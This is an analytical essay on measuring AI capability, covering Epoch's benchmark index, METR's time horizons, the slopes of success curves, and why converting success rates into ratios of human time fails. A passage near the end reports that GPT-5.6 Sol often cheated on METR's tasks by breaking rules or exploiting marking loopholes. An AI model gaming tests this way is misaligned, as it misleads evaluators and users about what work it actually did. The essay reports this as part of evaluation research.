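The index is least reliable for benchmarks that almost every model fails. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because most scores lie on the flat part of the curve.

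FrontierMath Erdős shows how little such scores can settle. Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures, which is log-odds of −3.5. According to the formula, the list's difficulty is then Astra's capability plus 3.5 divided by the slope:

D = 167 + 3.5/α

With ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, the difficulty is about 184, and at 14 points a year the best model would reach 50% in a little over a year. With WeirdML's slope of 0.08, the difficulty is about 211, and reaching 50% would take about three years at the same rate.

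The other systems solved none of the conjectures, but this doesn't help to choose between the slopes. If the attempts were independent, a model with GPT-5.6 Sol's index value would have about a 55% chance of solving none with the steeper slope and a 28% chance with the shallower one. It is also unclear whether any smooth curve fits this list, because Astra solved two conjectures almost every time and failed on most of the others in every attempt.

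Perfect contest scores cause the opposite problem, because they set no upper limit on capability. The current method can't handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so it replaces them with 0.1% and 99.9%. A perfect olympiad score would count as 99.9%, or log-odds of 6.9, even though six successes out of six are compatible with a true success rate of 61%, or log-odds of 0.4. The method can account for this uncertainty only through its estimate of how noisy the benchmark is.

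A benchmark that the best models have mastered still helps place weaker models and link older tests to newer ones. But the best models' positions then depend on harder benchmarks they haven't mastered. The best models' intervals are already wide, at 6.4 points for Claude Fable 5 compared with 2.8 for o1. One reason is that Fable 5 lies well above both fixed points, while o1 lies between them. A shortage of benchmarks at the right difficulty probably contributes too.

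### Rankings, rates and ratios

The index supports a ranking when the gaps between models are large. GPT-5 is 24 points above GPT-4, and no reasonable choice of benchmarks would reverse that. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are within 1.5 points of one another, which is about five weeks of progress, so a few new scores could easily change their order. Epoch AI acknowledges that a specialised model can rank low overall and still be the best choice for its speciality.

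Measuring rates of change takes more than a ranking, because a one-point difference has to mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. Epoch says that, in theory, it does on its index. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the size of the intervals comes from modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ.

The paper's results give this objection some support. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it predicted hidden scores as well as the S-shaped curve did, with an R² of 0.87. On the S-shaped curve, going from 50% to 73% takes as much extra capability as going from 73% to 88%. On the straight line, the first step takes about 1.5 times as much as the second. The choice of curve matters less where benchmarks overlap, because a model near the end of one benchmark's curve may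 be near the middle of another's, where the two shapes are similar.

The estimated pace of progress stayed similar when the set of benchmarks changed. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 units a year. When they repeated the analysis 100 times with random sets of benchmarks removed, 95% of the estimates were between 0.43 and 0.64. Adding the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the estimate to 0.42.

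Changes in the pace of progress are harder to establish. Epoch AI reports that progress rose from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards. It also reports that growth in time horizons sped up that year, but by only 40%. The paper's detection method falsely detected an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulations that had none. A real acceleration is likely because both measures show one, but it is less certain that the pace nearly doubled.

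Ratios of index values are not meaningful because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. For example, GPT-5's score is 66% higher than GPT-4's on the paper's scale but 19% higher on the current public one. Ratios of differences vary less between the two scales. The gain from GPT-4 to o1 was 1.8 times the gain from o1 to GPT-5 on the paper's scale and 2.2 times on the public one.

A difference in index values can be converted to a ratio of odds only for a particular benchmark, because benchmarks have different slopes (α). Ten extra points multiply a model's odds of success by e^(10α), which is about 2.2 on WeirdML and about 8 on ARC-AGI, so a ten-point lead doesn't make a model a fixed number of times better. On Codeforces, by contrast, every problem has the same slope, so 400 rating points mean a tenfold change in the odds on any problem.

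## Human completion time as a common unit

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures a task's difficulty by how many minutes it takes a skilled human. Unlike the points on Epoch's index, minutes have a real zero and a familiar length. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the human completion time of tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

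### How METR measures a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the method. The January 2026 version has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The shortest tasks take a person seconds. One of the long tasks, described in a review on the blog emptysqua.re, is to speed up a Python program with a graphics chip, which takes a specialist about eight hours.

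METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the models. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that takes one person one hour and another four hours counts as two hours long.

This mean excludes failed attempts, so a task that most people fail can still look short. If two people out of ten finish in an hour and the other eight give up, the task counts as a one-hour task. When too few people succeed, METR uses an expert's estimate instead.

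Each model attempts every task several times. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

log-odds of success = α − β log₂(t)

Here t is the time a person needs, α is higher for more capable models, and β is the amount of log-odds a model loses each time the task doubles in length. The log-odds are zero, and the chance of success 50%, when log₂(t) = α/β. Calling that length h, the formula becomes

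log-odds of success = β log₂(h/t)

Only the ratio of the horizon to the task length matters. A 120-minute horizon is twice as long as a 60-minute one, whether we measure them in minutes or hours. If β is the same for all models, doubling the horizon adds the same amount to the log-odds of success on every task.

Human times could also link tests that share neither questions nor test-takers. Timing people on both tests would supply the constant that can't be determined from scores alone, but only if tasks that take people an hour are as hard for AI on one test as on the other.

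### What a doubling is worth

On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. These two figures are enough to work out its slope. A success rate of 80% is odds of four to one, or log-odds of 1.39. The longer horizon is 10.7 times the shorter one, which is 3.4 doublings. Dividing gives

β = 1.39 / 3.4 ≈ 0.4

Each time task length doubles, the odds that Opus 4.5 will complete the task fall by about a third. When its success rate is near 50%, that is a drop of about ten percentage points.

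GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to the forum user tdko. The same calculation gives a steeper slope of 0.56. The table shows the success rates these curves predict.

| Time a skilled person needs | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 95% | 97% |
| 25 minutes | 81% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 66% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 26% |
| 40 hours | 22% | 9% |

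Opus 4.5's time horizon is 2.1 times GPT-5's at 50% success but only 1.1 times at 80%, and GPT-5 is slightly ahead on the curves for tasks that take humans less than about 20 minutes. Saying that one model can handle tasks twice as long as another therefore requires giving the success rate.

Part of the difference in slope may be noise. Nguyen and Fithian found that, on 11 of 12 measures, a single slope for all models predicted results on unseen tasks better than separate slopes did.

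The curve is also an average over tasks that differ a lot. For tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Astra's results on the Erdős conjectures show a similar pattern. If GPT-5 has already failed a two-hour task several times, its chance of succeeding on the next attempt is probably below 50%.

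### The series from GPT-4 onwards

The first five rows of the table come from METR (2026), and the Claude Opus 4.6 figures come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Year | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
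| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | At least 16 hours | – |

The rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is far larger than the uncertainty in either figure, but the differences between neighbouring rows are small relative to the uncertainty. The estimates for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 each lie inside the other's interval, and the interval for Opus 4.6 contains the estimate for Opus 4.5.

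The horizons, and the ratios between them, also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the original GPT-4's fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5. GPT-5's horizon went from 26 times GPT-4's to 61 times. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and it considers the new set better overall.

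Moving the tests to different software had a smaller effect. Two of the five models METR compared, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better with the old software. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that had raised some recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The table's first five rows predate this correction.

Since June 2026, METR has relied more on other kinds of evidence. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026) used five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and an exercise in rating conceptual arguments. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review report, says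 the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that call for judgment.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures what the model can do without writing out its reasoning before it answers. Its rough estimate is 15 to 40 minutes, and the UK AI Security Institute got about 30 minutes on mathematics alone. Most of the difference between these figures and Mythos Preview's 16 hours probably comes from the conditions and the tasks, rather than from a decline in capability.

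### Equal ratios and equal steps

To fit its curve, METR assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's results for 26 models. They replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve, shared by all models, and fitted its shape to the results.

The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so tasks that take people half an hour were, on average, only slightly harder for the models than tasks that take two minutes. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

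The flexible curve predicted success on unseen tasks better than the straight line on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of these models' new horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals. The newest models have horizons above the flat stretch, so the ratios between them are easier to interpret.

Nguyen and Fithian's method also estimates each model's ability on the log-odds scale before converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to METR's horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a better record of how ability on these tasks has grown than of how long a task each model can handle. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend in METR's estimates.

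The longest tasks in the set take people about 30 hours, and nobody knows what the curve looks like beyond that. It could flatten again if 300-hour tasks mostly repeat the kinds of difficulty found in 30-hour ones, or become much steeper if they require something new, such as keeping a plan coherent for weeks.

Lewis's *General capability* (2026) argues that no measure of AI capability, including Epoch's index, has equal units, because each measures something related to capability rather than capability itself. Human time avoids part of this objection, since a two-hour task is twice as long as a one-hour task. But a model with twice the time horizon isn't necessarily twice as capable or twice as useful.

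### An hour of other kinds of work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and using a computer's graphical interface. Much of the data was less reliable than the data from METR's own tasks. METR found similar exponential trends but different horizons, and it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Tasks that take people an hour can therefore be far harder for a model in one domain than in another.

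In some domains, human completion time barely predicts AI success. Nguyen and Fithian point to the low correlation in METR's own results on video understanding, and to a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found a weak relationship across a broad range of economic tasks. A curve fitted in such a domain will still cross 50% somewhere, but the resulting horizon is little help in predicting which tasks the model can do.

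The UK AI Security Institute tracks time horizons for cyber tasks separately. A model can therefore have different horizons for cyber tasks and for METR's mixture of tasks, and both can be correct.

Results from inside an AI company better show how the unit works on ordinary research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March.

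The October figures give a slope of about 0.46 per doubling, close to the value for Opus 4.5 on METR's tasks. The 50% horizon is a little over two hours, far below the 16 hours or more that METR reported for Mythos Preview in the spring. This calculation is rough because it uses only two groups of tasks, and OpenAI estimated both the human times and the successes. The figures also describe different models, and OpenAI's researchers decide which tasks to give to the agents.

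The type of task affected success more than its length did. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. That is a gap of 2.4 in log-odds, equivalent to making a task about 40 times longer if each doubling in length lowers the log-odds by 0.46. Some of the gap may be because the coding tasks took longer.

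In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can do. This is a fair objection to forecasts that treat the horizon as the length of any job AI can do. It is less fair as a criticism of METR's measurement, because METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most real work. METR also says that its times reflect what a new employee or freelancer would need, and that people who know a project well may be much faster.

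Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, doubts that the benchmark measures much of substance. He objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people, and he lists differences between its tasks and real work that METR itself acknowledges, such as that the tasks never involve working with or against other agents and that mistakes rarely carry a penalty. An unrepresentative group would have a limited effect on comparisons between models. If everyone METR timed took twice as long as a typical professional, all the horizons would be twice as long as they should be, but the ratios between them would stay the same. Tasks that suit AI unusually well are a bigger problem, because models may improve on them faster than on other work.

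Results on the judgment tasks in METR's November update support that concern. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Passing the tests and finishing the job

Automatic scoring can make an hour of human work look easier than it is. In August 2025, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source software projects. The projects' developers had already completed these tasks, taking 20 minutes to four hours on each and 1.3 hours on average.

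The model passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. This is about the rate expected of a model with a one-hour horizon. METR then reviewed 15 of the model's solutions by hand, and none was good enough for the projects to accept without further work.

Four of the 15 solutions had passed all the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had inadequate documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four, about a third of the time the original work took. The average for all 15 was 42 minutes.

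The developers' times covered the whole job, including documentation and tests, but automatic marking gave the model full credit for getting the core of the program right. A time horizon based on automatic marking therefore compares the human time for a complete job with the AI's success at part of it. The developers would probably have finished sooner if METR had asked them to write only enough code to pass the automatic marking, and the model's horizon would then have been shorter.

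The study is too small to show how much shorter. Zero acceptable solutions out of 15 is compatible with a true acceptance rate of up to 18%, and zero out of the four that passed the tests is compatible with a rate of up to 53%. The two projects also have unusually high standards, METR's reviewers estimated the repair times without doing the repairs, and the model used a simple harness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now an old model, so the result is more useful as a warning about automatic marking than as evidence of what current models can do.

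### Where the scale runs out

METR's set of 228 tasks includes 31 that take a person eight hours or more. METR measured human completion times for only five of these, and the other 26 have estimated times. Across the whole set, 29% of the tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time.

With so few long tasks, small differences in success rates have a large effect on the horizon. At a slope of 0.4, raising a model's success rate from 50% to 60% is equivalent to doubling its horizon. If a model solved half of the 31 long tasks, and these were the only evidence, the margin of error would be about ±18 percentage points. The estimated horizon could then be off by a factor of about three and a half in either direction.

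Opus 4.6 could solve some of the hardest tasks, so METR had few failures from which to calculate an upper limit, and the model's interval reaches 66 hours as a result. In a post that Lee quotes, David Rein of METR warned, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR now labels all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

Cheating is another problem. In June, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model with the same harness. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, cheating here means breaking a task's rules or exploiting a loophole. R&D World gives the three time horizons METR calculated.

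| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours) |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gives Sol an estimate of 11.3 hours, about level with Opus 4.6 and below Mythos Preview. This rule is sensible for anyone who wants work done as instructed, but it may understate Sol's ability, because a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting the cheating attempts as successes may overstate ability, because finding a loophole in the marking can be much easier than doing the work. Excluding them removes results from some of the most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

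Sol's highest horizon is 24 times its lowest, but the corresponding success rates may be closer. On an 11.3-hour task, Sol's success rate is 50% by definition if cheating counts as failure. If Sol had a 270-hour horizon and Opus 4.5's slope, the rate would be about 86%. Because the slope is shallow, a disagreement over how to mark some attempts produces a very large difference in hours.

### Timing contests, bugs and open problems

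For timed contest problems, the share of contestants who solve a problem is a better guide to its difficulty than the mean time of those who succeed, because the time limit caps that mean. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, nobody can spend more than four and a half hours on a problem. Problem 6 in 2025 was far harder than problem 1, but the few contestants who solved it also finished within that limit, so the mean successful times for the two problems would be fairly similar.

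Several short problems don't add up to one long task. METR would not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one at the same time. Likewise, solving all six olympiad problems is six tasks of an hour or two each, not one nine-hour task, and a programming contest with 12 problems is not one long task.

Measuring human completion time works better with planted bugs. Testers can give a program to several security professionals and time how long it takes someone to supply an input that triggers the bug. This would put a small circuit and a network analyser on the same scale without assuming they are equally hard to search.

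Part of the time a person would need to find and trigger a bug is spent searching, which many people can do at once. METR doesn't count looking for needles in a 10-million-word haystack as one long task. A bug in millions of lines of code might take one person weeks to find and then an hour to trigger, so its length on METR's scale depends on which part the testers time. Every system in DARPA's final missed the encryption-related bugs in curl, which suggests that triggering a bug can matter more for AI than finding it.

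Some security contests record a task's first-solve time, which is how long the fastest team took to solve it. This is easy to collect, but it depends on how many teams entered. Suppose each team's time follows an exponential distribution, a standard model for waiting times, with a mean of ten hours. On the same task, the fastest of ten teams would take an hour on average, and the fastest of 100 would take six minutes. A first-solve time can also be long because the teams tried other tasks first. First-solve times are therefore a poor way to rank tasks by difficulty for AI, especially when the tasks come from different contests.

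In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine security experts to estimate how much AI would help attackers, given its results on security benchmarks. The experts' estimates varied more as the benchmark tasks became harder.

An open problem has no human completion time. Erdős posed conjecture 1 in 1931, but the 95 years since then are calendar time, and nobody knows how many hours mathematicians spent on it. Even a complete record of those hours would give only a minimum, because a conjecture still unsolved after 10,000 hours of work might need 10,001 hours or ten million. Astra's disproof of the conjecture doesn't show how long a person would have taken.

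Experts could estimate how long an open conjecture would take to resolve, as they estimate times for most of METR's long tasks. But they can usually see what a solution to those tasks involves. For an open conjecture, they would have to guess which method will work, and whether any known method will.

METR has also developed a measure for work without a fixed finishing point. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person and an AI model achieve the same improvement. The model is cheaper below that budget, and the person is cheaper above it. METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models had horizons between $0 and $3,300.

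The speedrun works for this purpose because every small gain counts and people have recorded 82 improvements. A conjecture has no comparable steps that a benchmark can score, since a proof that is 90% complete may be missing the only hard part. Astra's disproof of conjecture 74 cost $218 in the benchmark run, but no one knows what a human disproof would have cost.

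## What the cases allow one to say about orders of magnitude

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Claiming that one AI system is an order of magnitude ahead of another, or that one set of problems is three orders of magnitude harder, requires a quantity that can be meaningfully multiplied by ten. A success rate meets this requirement only as a count of tasks solved, and a system that already solves more than a tenth of the tasks cannot solve ten times as many. The tests in the earlier sections differ in which other quantities they provide for such comparisons.

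| Kind of test | Number of tasks | What sets the difficulty | Ceiling or floor | Unit that supports ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs (DARPA's final) | 63 | Where and how the organisers plant them | Near the ceiling (86%) | None |
| Native bugs | Unknown | Nobody sets it | Neither, only a count | None |
| Olympiad problems | 6 a year | The organisers' choice, with human marks as a check | At the ceiling (42 of 42 points) | None across years |
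| Rated Codeforces problems | Known | Human contestants' results | At the floor on hard problems in June 2025 | Rating points (400 for ten times the odds) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 43 | The authors' judgement | Near the ceiling (42 of 43) | None |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | Unknown, though one mathematician chose the list | Near the floor (2 of 68) | Dollars per solution |
| Announced solutions to open problems | Usually undisclosed | Unknown | Neither, only successes | None |
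| METR's tasks | 228 | The time skilled people need | Unreliable above 16 hours | Minutes of human work |

Rating points and minutes both come from people who attempted the same kind of task as the AI systems. Olympiad marks do too, but marks from different years aren't on one scale.

The dollar figures in the Erdős row come from Adamczewski and Bloom, who estimate that a solution costs roughly $10,000, since an attempt costs up to $300 and about 3% of attempts succeed. Astra's true success rate could be from 0.4% to 10%, which puts the cost between $3,000 and $75,000. That range is wide, but it is still an order-of-magnitude estimate, and it doesn't depend on knowing how hard the conjectures are. It applies to conjectures of the same sort that Astra has not yet tried. The next solution from this list would probably cost more, because Astra has already solved the ones it finds easiest.

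### Lizka's objection and the reply

Lizka argues that most benchmark scores have no natural unit. A typical benchmark is a mix of tasks, scored by the fraction completed. Whoever chooses and weights the tasks stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others. She accepts such scores as evidence for loose rankings and for milestones, such as whether any model can yet do a certain task, but not for claims that progress is slowing down or that AI is more than halfway to superhuman coding.

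Her example is the original FrontierMath set of 300 problems. If a new model scores 20 percentage points higher than the last one, it has solved 60 more problems. It may have become much better at mathematics in general, or it may have picked up one skill that 60 similar problems happened to need. Finding out which requires looking at the problems themselves, which means using the benchmark as a collection of test cases rather than as a measuring instrument. She thinks even the ranking of models is uncertain, because some do worse than others on the easier tiers but better on the hardest.

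Lizka has more confidence in measures that estimate a real quantity directly, such as METR's time horizons, an AI agent's profits, or how much AI speeds up people's work. (She mentions that she is friends with one of METR's researchers.) She also accepts units that belong to the activity itself, such as Elo ratings in a game. She worries less about a mixed set of tasks if they were sampled on some principle, which she understands was the aim with GDPval, a test of office and professional work.

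She would also like people to pay more attention to how much AI is actually used. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 4% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged the use of AI in April 2026, and 25% did in August. That is a sixfold rise in four months, and calculating it requires no difficulty scale. However, some of the rise may reflect a new habit of acknowledging AI, and only 6% of the preprints credited it with a substantial research contribution.

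Results in a natural unit can't always be compared as a ratio. The expenditure horizons that METR calculated for six models, the budgets below which a model is cheaper than a person, ran from $0 to $3,300. According to The Decoder, the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 on the task turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. They are better at this task than the two older models, but the ratio of $3,300 to $0 is undefined.

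Lizka is sceptical that combining many benchmarks would help. Benchmarks resemble one another, so she suggests that 20 of them with the same trend might amount to about three independent pieces of evidence. Benchmark makers also want tests that separate the current models, so if models cluster at certain levels of ability, the pool of benchmarks may contain too many tasks around those levels.

The paper in which Ho and colleagues published their common scale predates her post but contains the main reply to it. They concede that a single number can't fully describe what a model can do, and say they chose one for simplicity. They argue that it works, since the estimated capability of the best models rises fairly steadily over time, even though the fitting program receives no release dates, and the order of the models matches users' experience.

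They also try to explain the unit by comparing differences in capability with the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5. By that measure, OpenAI's o1-mini at its high setting is about half a jump above GPT-4. They admit this has limits, because people have only vague intuitions about models and it's hard to say what a system two jumps beyond the current best could do. As an alternative, they convert capability into time horizons. The best models gain 0.55 units a year, which multiplies the horizon by about 7.6.

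This reply is good evidence that benchmark scores are not too distorted to be useful, because a badly distorted scale would be unlikely to predict held-out scores to within about ten percentage points. It is weaker evidence that the units are equal, because a straight line predicted those scores as well as the S-shaped curve did, and the two imply different units.

A recent claim about Anthropic depends on each point of an index representing the same amount of improvement. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes a November 2026 METR report, which found that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR measured this on Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Moving the zero or rescaling the whole index would not change the 1.9. But if a point near the top of the index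 represented 30% less improvement than a point lower down, the true figure would be about 1.3.

### From success rates to human time: a conversion that fails

Time horizons make it tempting to turn any two success rates into a ratio of human times. If the log-odds of success fall by β each time a task doubles in length, a gap of G in log-odds corresponds to G/β doublings, and the ratio of the two task lengths is

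R = 2^(G/β)

GPT-6 Astra solved 42 of the 43 Tier 4 problems and two of the 68 Erdős conjectures, a gap of about 7.2 in log-odds. With the slope calculated for Claude Opus 4.5 on METR's tasks, 0.4 per doubling of the time a person needs, the gap is 18 doublings, so the conjectures would take a person about 260,000 times as long as the Tier 4 problems. With twice that slope, the gap is nine doublings, or a factor of about 500.

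Suppose that a specialist needs eight hours for a Tier 4 problem. A typical conjecture would then take about 1,000 years of full-time work according to the first answer, and about two years according to the second.

The success rates are uncertain too. Their 95% intervals allow a gap of anything from about 4 to 10 units.

| Gap in log-odds | Ratio of human times at slope 0.4 | Ratio at slope 0.8 |
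|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000 | 32 |
| 7.2 | 260,000 | 500 |
| 10 | 34 million | 5,800 |

The largest value in the table is about a million times the smallest, so we can't determine the order of magnitude. The table exaggerates the effect of chance, because the two success rates are unlikely to both be at the far ends of their intervals. If we treat the two errors as independent, the gap is roughly 4.8 to 9.7. Even with the slope fixed at 0.4, the ratio then ranges from about 4,000 to 20 million.

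There is little reason to fix the slope at that value, which comes from a different model and mostly from software tasks. Nobody has measured a slope for research mathematics. GPT-5's slope on METR's original tasks was 0.56, which would reduce the 260,000 to about 7,400. METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours, so even for software the slope is a guess for tasks of the length considered here.

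The two tests also differed in that a Tier 4 problem needs a correct answer, while a conjecture needs a complete proof in Lean. If having to formalize proofs lowered Astra's log-odds by two units, removing that requirement would make the ratio 32 times smaller at a slope of 0.4.

The budgets may differ as well. On the conjectures, the software counted Astra's usage at about half its real price, and Adamczewski and Bloom calculate that the attempts that reached the $300 limit had actually spent $545 to $572. They corrected the score afterwards, but Astra may still have paced its work differently from a model shown its real spending, because its budget tool showed about $140 left when it had already spent $300.

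Bloom's conjectures are clearly much harder for Astra than the Tier 4 problems, but these scores don't measure how much longer the conjectures would take a person.

### From minutes to hours: a conversion that holds

METR's estimate for GPT-4 is 3.5 minutes, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 6.9 minutes. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR gives at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Sixteen hours is 960 minutes, so the ratio is

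960 / 3.5 ≈ 270

The intervals allow a growth factor anywhere from about 70 (8.5 hours against 6.9 minutes) to about 2,000 (55 hours against 1.6 minutes). That range is too wide to tell whether the true growth was a hundredfold or a thousandfold, but even its low end is more than tenfold.

This conclusion also holds if we allow for errors that the intervals don't cover. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models, so some of the growth in horizons may have required little gain in ability. If we count that whole range as within GPT-4's ability and treat its horizon as 30 minutes, Mythos Preview's is still 32 times as long, or 17 times if we use the lower end of its interval.

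The human times may also be wrong, but that matters here only if METR overestimated them more for the long tasks than for the short ones. To bring the factor of 270 below ten, METR would have to have overestimated the long times by more than 27 times as much as the short ones. For the pessimistic factor of 70, it would have to be more than seven times as much. The second error is conceivable, since most of the longest tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time, but it would be very large.

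The latest results are consistent with this. Kinniment and colleagues added longer tasks in November 2026, and Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task AI can finish reportedly doubles every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold per year. This account is second-hand. The tasks have also changed, so dividing a week by GPT-4's 3.5 minutes would combine results from two different tests.

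The factor of 270 applies only to the length of METR's tasks. On OpenAI's own research tasks, its agents had a 50% horizon of only about two hours in October, by the rough calculation in the previous section. Naam reports that the company's internal horizon at 80% success also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

The growth in task length is real, but it doesn't make Mythos Preview 270 times as capable as GPT-4. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6 had one of 12. Lewis points out that if capability were proportional to the time horizon, that single update would be a bigger advance than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone believes.

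### Why an error in the slope does more damage

Taking the base-10 logarithm of the formula for R shows why one conversion fails and the other holds:

log₁₀ R ≈ 0.3 × G / β

The left-hand side is the number of orders of magnitude. For a gap of 7.2 and a slope of 0.4, this number is 5.4. Doubling the slope halves it to 2.7, so the ratio falls from 260,000 to its square root, about 500.

When both times come from measurement, the ratio is simply

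R = t₂ / t₁

If t₂ is wrong by a factor of two, so is R. The 270 becomes 135 or 540, a change of 0.3 orders of magnitude, and the change would be the same if R were 270 million.

An error in the slope multiplies the exponent, while an error in a measured time multiplies only the result. An error in the gap, G, has an intermediate effect. At a slope of 0.4, each unit of error in G multiplies the ratio by 5.7, so three units multiply it by about 180.

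The slope matters less when the gap in success rates is small. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, a gain of about one unit of log-odds. The October results for longer and shorter tasks imply a slope of 0.46, and the March results imply 0.69. With the shallower slope, the agents could do tasks 4.9 times as long in October as in March at the same success rate, and with the steeper one, 2.9 times as long. These figures are approximate, partly because researchers may have given the agents different tasks in October, but both slopes give an increase of several times and less than tenfold.

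This is one reason to report time horizons at 50% success. The log-odds are zero there, so with plenty of tasks on both sides of that point, one can estimate it without relying much on the slope.

The same difficulty affects forecasts. Ho and colleagues convert capability into time with a slope of 3.69. Three more years at 0.55 units a year would add 1.65 units and multiply the time horizon by e^(3.69 × 1.65), or about 440. If the true slope were 20% lower, the factor would be about 130. Ho and colleagues forecast a time horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks, and call the extrapolation naive.

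### Claims that need no common scale

Some useful statements don't require comparing the difficulty of different tests. For each kind of statement, the table gives a sound example and an unsound one that people might easily draw from the same evidence.

| Type of claim | Sound | Unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Change on one fixed test | "Claude Fable 5 solved 88% of the Tier 4 problems and GPT-5.5 solved about 75%." | "Fable 5 is 17% better at mathematics." |
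| Dominance | "GPT-6 Astra beats GPT-5.6 Sol on all three of these tests, so it leads under any weighting of them." | "Astra beats Sol on all three tests, so it is better at every job." |
| First verified solution | "Astra has disproved a conjecture that nobody had settled before." | "Astra can now settle conjectures of this kind." |
| Lower bound from known human effort | "The model finished a task that took a skilled person 16 hours." | "The model can do any two-day job." |

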